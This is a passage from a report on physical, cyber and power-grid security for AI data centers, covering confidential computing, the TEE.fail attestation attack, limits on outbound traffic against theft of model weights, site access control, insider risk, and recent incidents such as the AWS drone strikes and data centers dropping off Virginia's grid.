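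6. If both reports pass, the model's owner sends the key to the weights, and the virtual machine decrypts them inside the protected area.
7. When the work ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before anyone else can use it. This also solves the problem of uncleared memory.

Confidential computing does not protect availability, because the operator can still switch off the server. Nor does it help if a flaw in the customer's own software lets an intruder into the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues also found that a dishonest host could see some details of the encrypted commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. Because the operator can no longer read the prompts, the model's owner has to do the logging that the access zone needs.

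*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its direct links to other GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. But Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe the memory of the B300, a Blackwell GPU, as behind a firewall and not encrypted. Whether the memory is encrypted matters only if someone can probe inside the GPU package, an attack that NVIDIA's protection does not claim to stop.

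Yin and Wang also tested isolation on a server with eight B300 GPUs, which the operator can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. Two tenants ran side by side, and each saw only its own GPUs. However, the operator's software sets the routes between the GPUs, and attestation covers neither that software nor the routes, so the tenants have to trust the operator on both.

### What confidential computing costs

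Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. The delays come from moving data, because each transfer between the main processor and the GPU takes a fixed amount of extra time and transfers run one at a time instead of overlapping. On a B300, Yin and Wang saw the transfer rate into the GPU fall from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. In their tests of text generation with default settings, output fell by 13–27%. Changing one scheduling option recovered 57% of the loss in their main test. Loading a large model took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one they wrote.

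With careful configuration, Asad and Grunseid reduced the performance loss for inference on B200s to about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Poor configurations reduced performance by 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, entirely because of encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange. Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business. Both tested single servers, so the loss could be larger or smaller in a run across thousands of servers.

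At the invented site from the previous section, a day of computing is worth $3.6 million, so a loss of 10–13% would cost $131–171 million a year. Confidential computing that halved the chance of a $5 billion theft would pay for itself only if the original chance was above 5–7% a year, which is higher than the top of the register's range. With the 3% loss of well-configured inference, the break-even chance falls to about 1.6% a year. On these figures, confidential computing is easier to justify for inference, especially on rented machines, than for training in a developer's own building.

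### A cheap attack on attestation

Attestation fails if someone steals the keys that sign the reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this with less than $1,000 of equipment. They put a probe between a server's processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The processor's encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same value. This let the team build a dictionary of encrypted values and use it to work out the key used to authenticate an Intel processor's attestation reports.

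With that key, they could sign false reports that passed as genuine. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. As a result, their machine passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection.

Two earlier attacks of this kind, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older generation of memory. Intel (2025) said after the new attack that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in its current processors.

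The attacker has to open the server and control its operating system. That rules out remote intruders, but some of the operator's staff may have both kinds of access. They are among the people confidential computing is meant to keep out. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers send keys only to specific processors they know are in a secure place. A customer who does this still depends on the operator's locks, cameras and staff checks. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a remote administrator or a hacked host, but poorly against a technician with unsupervised access to the rack.

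### Access to checkpoints

The storage zone may be the easiest place to steal a model, because it holds the checkpoints. Encrypting the files makes a stolen drive useless, but it doesn't stop a thief who uses an account with permission to read them. An operator could divide the permissions like this:

| Who | Write | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | New checkpoints | The latest one, when restarting | No |
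| Evaluation job | No | Selected checkpoints, inside the cluster | No |
| Researcher | No | No, but can start approved jobs that read them | No |
| Storage administrator | No | Encrypted files, without the keys | With a second person's approval |
| Key administrator | No | Keys, without the files | No |

No person in this table can copy a usable checkpoint alone. Guo and Tomlinson note that bulk storage in AI data centers often has only two basic operations, storing and fetching an object, so the rules that enforce this restriction should be fairly simple. The drawback is that researchers can't copy a checkpoint to their own machine to investigate a problem, so the cluster needs good tools for investigating it there.

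An attacker might alter a checkpoint so that the training run continues from the tampered version. To prevent this, the training job can sign each checkpoint when saving it and check the signature before restarting from it. Smith and Ingram recommend signatures or checksums for models from outside sources too, and settings that stop a model file from running code when it loads. They warn that these settings can fail with old files. For example, newer versions of Keras, a toolkit for building models, have a safe mode but may still load harmful code from a file in an older format.

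### Links between sites that train together

Some training runs need more power than one site can supply, so developers spread them over several sites. Microsoft, for example, connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables (Guo and Tomlinson). An attacker who taps such a cable could read the traffic, or intercept and change it.

The links between training sites carry a lot of valuable data. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights and exchange a two-byte correction for each weight. Each full exchange is then two terabytes, the same size as the model stored at two bytes per weight. Completing the exchange in ten seconds requires a link that carries 1.6 terabits per second, and a thief with access to that link could send out the whole model in the same time.

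The operator should encrypt the link between sites end to end and require the equipment at each site to authenticate to the other. Limiting the link's speed would slow training, so the limit on outbound data has to apply at the boundary of the whole group of sites. An intruder at one site can then use the fast link to reach the others, so the group is only as secure as its least secure site.

### Limiting outbound traffic

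An outbound limit gives staff more time to notice a theft if the model is larger or the allowed transfer rate is lower. The two-terabyte model in the last example is 16 trillion bits, so copying it out would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief can shorten these times by storing each weight less precisely. Smith and Ingram say this technique, called quantization, may slightly reduce a model's accuracy. Some of the models that Asad and Grunseid tested use only four bits per weight. At that precision, the same model would take up half a terabyte.

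| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A training site can operate under a very low limit on outgoing data, because it sends out little besides logs and status reports until the model is finished. Staff can then carry the model out on an encrypted drive, or raise the limit briefly under supervision. Some designs for the most valuable models go further and use hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

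An inference site has to send answers to its users all day. A service that produces a million tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at four bytes each, needs 4 megabytes, or 32 megabits, per second. At that rate, a thief could transfer the two-terabyte model out in under six days, and the compressed version in a day and a half. The limit on outbound traffic has to be higher than that to handle busy hours, and a thief could use the spare capacity at night. A service that sends images or video needs far more bandwidth.

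Theft is also harder to spot at an inference site, because the stolen data leaves among millions of legitimate answers. The gateway could compare the amount of data going out with the number of tokens the model has produced and block any excess. The operator could also spread the service over ten sites, each with a tenth of the limit, so that copying the full model from any one site would take 58 days. But the operator would then have ten copies of the weights to guard, and a thief who broke into all ten sites could take a tenth of the model from each and finish in under six days.

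## Protecting the site and controlling who enters

Someone inside the building could carry the weights out on a drive, which a limit on outbound traffic would not stop. They could also wreck the pumps, or open a server and attach a probe, as the TEE.fail team did. Operators therefore put barriers around the computers and restrict what their own staff can do inside those barriers.

Many people in the industry worry about these threats. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) cites a 2026 AFCOM survey in which more than half of data center professionals named human threats, from inside or outside the company, as their biggest security risk. "Human threats" could include hackers as well as burglars. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, cites a survey in which 61% called physical security a leading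 threat, up from 40% in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. These figures measure concern, not how often attacks happen. The Uptime survey found that power problems were the leading cause of outages.

### Barriers and response time

A fence or a locked door only delays an intruder. The delay is useful if guards arrive before the intruder has finished, so the time the intruder still needs after the first alarm matters most.

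Suppose an intruder needs one minute to climb the fence, two to cross the yard, four to break through the outer door, three to enter a hall and one to open a rack, for a total of 11 minutes. Guards who need six minutes to arrive will be in time if a sensor on the fence detects the climb. If that sensor is broken and the first alarm comes from the hall door, only four minutes remain and the guards will be too late. Fixing the sensor would solve this problem, whereas a higher fence would only delay the intruder before the alarm.

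| Layer | Purpose | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Avoid floods, fuel depots and roads where a vehicle bomb could stop | Someone builds a road or depot nearby later | Planning notices, yearly review |
| Fence | Delay intruders and raise the alarm | Guards ignore a sensor that gives many false alarms | A test climb brings no response |
| Gate | Stop vehicles and check deliveries | A second vehicle follows the first one through | Cameras count more vehicles than the log |
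| Guards | Investigate alarms and stop intruders | Too few are on duty, or they know the routine too well | Slow arrival in timed drills |
| Identity checks | Admit only people with current permission | Someone lends a badge or holds a door open | A badge leaves a room it never entered |
| Cameras | Show who did what | They have blind spots, or the system deletes recordings too soon | Staff cannot trace a test visitor's route |
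| Two-person rule | Keep anyone from working alone near the most valuable machines | One person wanders off, or both conspire | Video shows one person where the log shows two |
| Locked rack | Limit each technician to the machines due for repair | Many racks share one key | A rack opens with no repair on the schedule |
| Device and media checks | Keep recorders out and drives in | Guards search visitors but wave staff through | A test item gets past, or the drive count is wrong |

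Operators can rarely choose a location freely because they need land with a grid connection. The American Security Project cites an analysis that found 79% of 97 data center markets exposed to acute hazards such as floods, extreme wind and wildfire. SP 800-53 has a control for choosing a location, PE-23, but none of its three baselines includes it, so the operator has to add it. Distance from the road helps because blast pressure falls steeply as it spreads. But a remote site may also be far from the police and the fire service.

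A badge alone doesn't confirm who is carrying it. A fingerprint or iris scan ties the badge to a person, and a booth that holds one person at a time stops a second from following them in. The computers that control the doors also need protection, which the next section covers.

The two-person rule is weaker if the same colleagues always work together. Suppose 200 technicians work the same shifts, and two of them are planning a theft. If software pairs everyone at random, those two will be paired on about one shift in 199. Over 250 shifts, however, they have a 72% chance of being paired at least once. Random pairing therefore delays a conspiracy and makes it harder to plan, but the operator still needs cameras and a count of the drives.

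Drives also leave a data center when they fail. If a site has 20,000 drives and 1% fail each year, technicians remove 200 a year, and some may still hold readable data. The manufacturer may want them back under warranty. The operator should pay to keep any drive that has held model weights, record its serial number and have two people watch it being shredded. Staff can leave phones and personal laptops in lockers and use tools and laptops that never leave the site.

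### Construction

These security layers barely exist during construction. The fence has gaps, and thousands of contractors come and go, many employed by subcontractors the operator has never met. A contractor could copy the floor plans, hide a transmitter above a ceiling or tamper with a controller that will later run the cooling. Bloomberg Government reports that Salute, a large data center services company, now supplies guards and security technology from the first stages of construction.

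Managing badges is a large task on its own. Suppose 4,000 contractors are on site at any time, and each stays four months on average. Over two years, the operator issues 24,000 badges. If it fails to cancel 1% of them, 240 people who have left can still get in. Badges should therefore expire automatically after a few weeks unless the contractor's manager renews them.

The operator also needs a fixed date on which each hall stops being a building site. Before the accelerators arrive, staff should cancel every construction badge for that hall, change its locks and the default passwords on its controllers, and search it. Searchers can compare the hall with photographs taken before builders closed the walls and ceilings. Large sites often open in stages, so one hall may be training a model while builders finish the next. The builders then need their own gate, a solid barrier between them and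 the working hall, and badges that don't open any door on the working side.

### Vetting, permissions and departures

The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. That ratio depends heavily on whether honest mistakes count as breaches. Even so, an insider is already past most of the barriers in the table.

Before giving people access, an employer vets them by confirming their identity, work history and qualifications and, where the law allows, checking for criminal convictions and conflicts of interest. No U.S. federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center, according to the American Security Project, although FedRAMP has physical security requirements for clouds that host federal systems.

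Remote staff need the same checks, because an administrator at home may have more power over the servers than a guard at the gate does. Montgomery told Congress that North Korean agents had got inside Fortune 500 companies by stealing identities and posing as IT workers. An employer can reduce this risk by meeting each new administrator in person and checking that they match their documents and the recording of their interview. Vetting can also go out of date, since an honest employee may later run into debt or come under pressure from a criminal or a government. Checks are therefore worth repeating for the few people who can reach weights or keys.

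Least access means limiting people to the rooms, hours and systems their work requires. A pump technician's badge might open the pump room during a booked shift but never a GPU hall. Managers tend to add permissions when someone changes jobs and forget to remove the old ones, so they should review everyone's permissions several times a year.

Separation of duties divides a dangerous task between people. The manager who approves a badge should not be able to print it, and the person who runs the cameras should not be able to delete recordings alone. If technicians with rack keys have no administrator logins, and administrators have no rack keys, nobody can carry out an attack like TEE.fail alone. This slows repairs, since a fault at night may need two people instead of one.

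When someone leaves, the personnel department should tell the access team in advance so that badges, logins and remote connections stop working at the same time. Staff then collect keys and laptops, change any shared passwords the person knew, and review what the person copied in recent weeks. Contractors are easier to miss because their employer may not report that they have left. Comparing active badges each month with the payroll and the contractors' staff lists will reveal any that should have been cancelled.

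### The recording device at OpenAI

A recent criminal case involved an AI company's office, not a data center. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which gives the prosecution's account, dates the installation to about 28 September and states that cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several days, although he was not authorized to use it.

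The conference room itself had no camera at the time, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI added one, which the FBI says filmed the engineer entering and looking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He faces no espionage charge, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). In November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*).

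The device, whoever planted it, was in place for about two days before anyone found it. A recorder could capture the short secrets Thiergart worries about, such as a training method explained in a meeting. An operator can protect meeting rooms cheaply with a lock that admits only named people, a camera on the door, covers on unused ports and a search before important meetings. Rooms where staff discuss the most valuable models may also need shielding to stop electrical signals from leaking out, which a later section covers.

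If the FBI's account is right, the engineer could still enter the room after OpenAI found the device. Leaving a suspect's access in place can produce evidence, as it apparently did here, but it also gives the suspect more time. An employer in this position should first quietly cut off access to weights and source code.

### Local opposition

Some threats come from near the site. Bloomberg Government reports that someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data center. It also reports that the FBI has increased its contact with operators, and that Salute saw "an incredible uptick" in security inquiries in spring 2026. Salute sells security, so its remark is weak evidence of rising danger, but it suggests that operators are worried. The American Security Project writes that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators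 and other outdoor equipment, but it describes no particular attack.

The Indianapolis shooting happened at a private house, so a site fence could not have prevented it. Operators can keep employees' addresses out of public documents, give staff and local officials a number to call about threats, and pass those threats to the police. On the site, generators, transformers and coolers outside the main building need their own barriers and cameras. Guards also need clear instructions on lawful protest. Most people who object to a data center's noise or power use pose no danger, and treating them as intruders could make the conflict worse.

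### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). AWS told customers in a notice quoted by 404 Media that the fire department had shut off both the mains supply and the generators at one site. Backup power could not keep that site running because the firefighters needed the electricity off.

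AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers who had copied their systems to a second zone could therefore lose both copies at once. Rented servers, storage and databases failed, causing banking, payment, ride-sharing and food delivery services to fail too. According to Montgomery, this affected millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

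AWS initially expected to restore the first zone's connection within hours. Two months later, it expected several more months of work and had waived about $150 million in charges, according to daily.dev's summary of an Ars Technica report. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then, the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones, more than AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

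Customers with data elsewhere did much better. AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems overnight. An AI developer could not count on moving a large training run that quickly, because few sites have enough idle accelerators.

### What operators and states can do about military attack

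An operator's best protection is to keep copies far apart. Backups should be in another country, or at least outside the range of the same conflict, since the same enemy may attack two zones in one region. For a training run, the operator should send encrypted checkpoints abroad and keep the keys in a third location. Export rules may limit where the checkpoints can go.

A service that has to keep running needs spare computers as well as copies of its data. If it runs equally on *n* sites and has to survive the loss of any one, its total capacity must be *n*/(*n* − 1) times what its users need. That is twice the need with two sites, 1.5 times with three and 1.25 times with five. Surviving the loss of two sites out of three, as happened in the UAE, takes three times the need. For a service that needs 100 MW, the extra 50 MW required to survive the loss of one site out of three would cost about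 $2.2 billion at Epoch AI's average price. The operator can recover some of that cost by using the spare machines for work that it can interrupt. Renting capacity after an attack is a poor plan because demand for AI computing already exceeds supply, according to the American Security Project.

Developers should consider the risk of war when choosing a site. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises them to assess regional stability before building abroad. An operator's customers may also affect its risk of attack. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the US military, so an operator that hosts military work might keep it away from civilian services. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burying the computers would protect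 them from many drones, but the coolers, generators and power lines would still need access to the surface.

Brian Levine, a former Justice Department prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centers can take only a "minimal number" of steps against a bomb from a fighter jet. Only states can run air defences, threaten retaliation or negotiate a ceasefire, and many countries let only the authorities jam or shoot down drones. The American Security Project finds no legal framework that defines what the US government owes to privately owned American AI sites abroad, or who is liable if war disrupts them. An operator planning a site abroad should therefore ask the host government, before construction starts, whether its air defences cover the location and who will warn the staff of an attack.

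## Keeping power, cooling and building controls working

Ordinary faults, such as a failed power line, a battery fire or a step missed by a technician, stop far more data centers than drone attacks do. Operators install spare equipment to keep running through these faults, but a single cause can disable both the main equipment and the spares. AI sites are also now large enough to disturb the grid that supplies them, and regulators have begun to write rules to address this.

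### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a chip in several steps, most of which lower the voltage. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) describes a design whose main transformer reduces 345,000 volts to 13,200. The other figures in the table are typical values.

| Stage | Voltage | Backup |
|---|---|---|
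| Transmission line | 100,000 volts or more | A second line, ideally from another substation |
| Main transformer | Down to 13,200 or 34,500 volts | A spare transformer on the site |
| Circuits to the buildings | Unchanged | A second circuit; diesel or gas generators |
| Building transformer and switchboard | Down to 400–480 volts | UPS |
| Power supplies in the rack | Down to about 50 volts, direct current | Spare power supplies in the same rack; sometimes small batteries |
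| Regulators beside the chip | Down to less than 1 volt | Capacitors, for a tiny fraction of a second |

Each backup has to last only until the next one takes over. Capacitors cover milliseconds, UPS batteries cover minutes, and generators run for as long as fuel keeps arriving. The last stage, the regulator that powers the chip, has no real backup. It supplies 1,250 amperes to a chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts, and the chip stops if it fails.

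The type of UPS affects the grid as well as the computers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the main types in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites have central battery units of 2–5 MW, and others have 3–4 kW battery units in each rack. After a brief dip in voltage, both usually return the computers to grid power almost at once. A rotary UPS uses a spinning flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts, and it usually stays on the engine until someone switches it back by hand.

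Some developers build their own power supply first because a grid connection takes so long. Ghosh and colleagues propose opening a site on gas turbines and batteries after about 24 months, connecting it to the grid after four or five years, and then keeping some turbines as backup. Their computer simulations suggest this can work. Until the site is connected, it has no grid to fall back on, so it needs spare turbines.

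### Spare equipment and shared causes

Engineers write N for the number of units a system needs. N+1 adds one spare, and 2N means two separate sets, each able to do the whole job.

Suppose a hall needs four pumps, and each pump works 99% of the time. All four work together 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, of the time. With a fifth pump, the chance that at least four work is 0.99⁵ + 5 × 0.99⁴ × 0.01, or 99.90%. With two separate sets of four, the hall stops only if each set has at least one failed pump, which happens 0.0394², or about 0.16%, of the time. The last column of the table shows the results when each set of pumps also needs a controller that works 99.9% of the time.

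| Arrangement | Pumps | Hours without enough cooling per year | The same, counting controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 4 | 345 | 354 |
| N+1 | 5 | 8.6 | 17.3 |
| 2N | 8, in two sets | 13.6 | 14.3 |

If only the pumps can fail, five pumps are more reliable than two sets of four, because a pump in one set cannot replace a pump in the other. The two sets are more reliable once controller failures are included, because each set has its own controller, while the five pumps share one and all stop when it fails. This separation is the main reason to pay for 2N.

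Separate sets can still fail together if they run the same faulty software, stand in the same flooded basement or depend on the same maintenance crew. A shared cause that stops the hall for one day every ten years adds an average of 2.4 hours a year to every row of the table, and buying more pumps would not reduce it. For each pair of spares, an operator should list everything both depend on and decide which items are worth separating.

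### Why training makes power demand swing

Accelerators in a training run work in sync, and they use much more power while calculating than while waiting for each other's results. A whole site's power demand can therefore rise and fall with every training step, often within a second or two. The changes are larger when a job starts, saves a checkpoint or crashes. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained its Llama 3 models.

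Some grid operators limit how fast a customer's demand may change. According to Song and colleagues, Alberta allows 10 MW per minute and Denmark up to 60 MW per minute. A 50 MW drop in one second would be 300 times as fast as Alberta allows.

A generator's heavy rotor speeds up slightly when demand drops, and its controls then reduce the fuel or steam. The controls can correct a single change within seconds, but they can't keep up with demand that reverses every second or two. Repeated swings also twist the generator's shaft and can wear it out if they match a frequency at which the shaft naturally vibrates. Large grids also have natural oscillations, with periods of roughly one to ten seconds, close to the length of many training steps. A site whose demand swings in time with one of these oscillations could make it grow.

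E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* reports that NERC called the extreme power swings of AI training a "high impact" risk and found that many grid companies had no specific procedures for large loads. The physics is well understood, but without studies of individual sites, nobody can say how many are close to causing problems on the grid.

Operators can smooth the swings in power with software, capacitors or batteries. Software can make the accelerators do useless calculations while they wait. Suppose a job uses 100 MW for 80% of each step and 40 MW for the rest. Raising the low point to 80 MW cuts the swing from 60 MW to 20 MW but increases energy use by about 9%. Google reported in 2025 that software on its own AI chips had nearly halved the swings. The serious weakness of this method is that a crash can stop the smoothing program along with the job.

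Capacitors store a little energy and release it very quickly. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that power supplies with built-in capacitors cut the peak demand of its GB300 racks by up to 30% in a training test. The capacitors hold about 65 joules per GPU, enough to supply 500 watts for 0.13 seconds, so they can remove only the fastest part of a swing in power demand.

Batteries can cover a whole training step or the sudden drop after a crash. They cost more and take up space, and a swing every two seconds would charge and discharge them almost 16 million times a year, though only slightly each time. Most large sites will probably need both software for the regular swings and enough batteries for the worst crash. The measured results come from companies describing their own products, and they cover normal training better than crashes.

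### How Virginia lost 1,500 megawatts of demand

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. Song and colleagues put Virginia's operating capacity at 11,300 MW. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line there. Automatic equipment tried several times to switch the line back on, as designed, because most faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42–66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

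About 1,500 MW of data center demand then disappeared from the grid. NERC found that the data centers' own controls had moved them to backup power and that no utility equipment had disconnected them. At many sites, the controls counted voltage dips and switched to backup power after three within a minute. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect each site by hand.

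Generators were producing more power than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose as much as 7% above normal until operators switched off equipment that was raising it. The event caused no serious harm, but grid companies had planned for the sudden loss of generators, not for the sudden loss of so many customers.

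Each site's controls made sense on their own, since three dips in a minute might well come before a blackout, but too many sites had the same setting. A site can usually stay connected by running its computers on batteries during each dip and returning them to grid power right after. NERC also recommends that grid operators agree with large customers on how fast those customers may reconnect, because a sudden return of demand can be as disruptive as its loss.

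The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026 on the grid run by PJM, which covers all or part of 13 eastern states. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line out of service, and data centers drawing 2,970 MW disconnected. The loss of that demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures, and calls it the largest such event in its history. Its controllers restored the balance within nine minutes.

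Controllers may not always have that much room. Generators already running at minimum output cannot go lower, according to the trade magazine POWER.

### The rules for large loads

Data centers have so far had no duties under NERC's standards, which become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In May 2026, NERC issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), its highest level of alert, to the grid companies it oversees. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the companies had to answer 33 questions but face no penalty if they ignore the seven recommended actions.

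FERC decided that this was not enough. Six days before the July event, it issued an order giving NERC until 31 December to submit binding standards for data centers and similar loads, and until 1 March 2027 to submit a plan for more (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). NERC's members approved the first three standards in October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026), and NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

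The standards would cover sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100,000 volts or more. An August draft, which Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarises, has three main parts:

- Owners tell grid planners what makes the site disconnect and how it recovers, and update the data at least every 13 months.
- They follow instructions from grid operators and keep a working voice link with them.
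- They and the other owners of equipment at the connection install recorders that show what happened during a fault.

The recorders should make it easier to find the cause of events like the one in 2024, which NERC had to work out through discussions with data center owners. But the first standards do not require a site to stay connected through a dip, which engineers call ride-through. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027.

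PJM (2026) asked FERC in November to approve its own ride-through rules for sites of 50 MW or more, effective 16 January 2027. New sites would have to show that they comply before they connect. Existing sites would have a year to comply, counted from 16 January 2027 or from when they begin operating, whichever is later. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such sites and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030, so a rule for new sites alone would leave a large risk in place.

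Texas acted earlier, with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, that requires sites of 75 MW or more connecting after that year to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. Texas also has a ride-through rule, and a NERC working group has recommended using its voltage requirements nationwide, with changes. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) argues that the Texas rule shows firm regulation need not slow construction. However, Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells battery systems to data centers, and the first sites built to the rule had not opened when the article appeared.

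| Rule | Sites covered | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's first three standards | 50 MW or more, at 100,000 volts or more | Data, communication, fault recorders | With FERC |
| NERC's ride-through standard | To be decided | Stay connected through brief dips | Expected in 2027 |
| PJM's ride-through rules | 50 MW or more | Stay connected through brief dips | With FERC |
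| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW or more | Accept power cuts in an emergency | In force |
| Texas ride-through rule | Large electronic loads | Stay connected through brief dips | First sites about to open |

Ride-through rules may change how operators design AI sites. NVIDIA's example site has no UPS for most of its GPUs. Capacitors holding 65 joules per GPU could run a 72-GPU rack drawing 130 kW for about 36 milliseconds, which is shorter than any of the Virginia dips. Such a site would probably need more energy storage to comply, which would also protect its training runs.

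FERC is separately changing how large customers connect to the grid. In June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). FERC proposed to define a large load as 50 MW or more at 69,000 volts or more, so some sites could fall under the connection rules but not NERC's standards.

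The grid operators filed their reforms in November. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM wants to study new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on areas such as flexible demand. One grid operator already offers faster connections to customers who accept interruptions over a period of up to seven years while it builds new lines. This could suit a training site that can pause, but an inference service would need enough backup power to cover the interruptions.

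### Liquid cooling and its failures

A failed pump can stop a liquid-cooled hall even when the power is on. Suppose a rack uses 130 kW, producing 130,000 joules of heat per second, and its cooling loop holds 100 kilograms of water. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,186 joules, so warming all of it by 20 degrees takes about 8.4 million joules. If the loop stops shedding heat, the water warms by that much in about 64 seconds. At 227 kW, NVIDIA's planning figure for a newer rack, the same rise takes about 37 seconds.

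This calculation assumes the water keeps moving. If the pump stops, only the water already in the metal plates can absorb heat. A 1,000-watt chip with 50 grams of water in its plate would warm that water by 20 degrees in about four seconds. Chips slow down and then switch off when they get too hot, so overheating usually interrupts the run without ruining the machine. Frequent overheating can still shorten a chip's life.

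Chillers may need several minutes to restart after a power cut, so operators can store cold water to cover the gap. Keeping a 10 MW hall cool for five minutes takes about 72 cubic meters of water if the water warms by 10°C. The pumps that circulate it also need backup power. The worst case is that a UPS keeps the computers running after the pumps have stopped. To prevent this, the pumps and computers should have backup power that lasts about equally long, or the computers should shut down when the water stops flowing.

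Liquid cooling can also fail slowly. Dirt, corrosion or bacteria can block the narrow channels in the plates, and one chip then runs hotter than its neighbours. Moisture can condense on pipes that are colder than the surrounding air. Staff can catch these problems by filtering the liquid, testing it regularly and comparing temperatures across similar chips. A leak is more urgent. Sensors can close the valves to one rack automatically, but a false alarm then stops that rack, so some operators require two sensors to agree.

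Sites that cool by evaporation also depend on a steady water supply. Song and colleagues report that in 2026 a utility authority near Detroit suspended supply to one data center for 12 months. Dry coolers like those in NVIDIA's design can avoid much of this risk, but they use more electricity in hot weather.

### A battery fire in South Korea and a cooling failure near Chicago

On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center that runs many of the South Korean government's online services. The fire burned for about 22 hours. Workers had been preparing to move the UPS batteries, which stood close to the servers on the fifth floor, to the basement. The police concluded that the workers had not properly cut the power before disconnecting the batteries. The batteries were also more than ten years old, past the age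 at which their maker advised replacing them.

The government lost the use of 709 computer systems, including postal banking and identity services, and many took weeks to restore. The fire destroyed 96 of them. It also destroyed G-Drive, which stored 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files and had no backup elsewhere.

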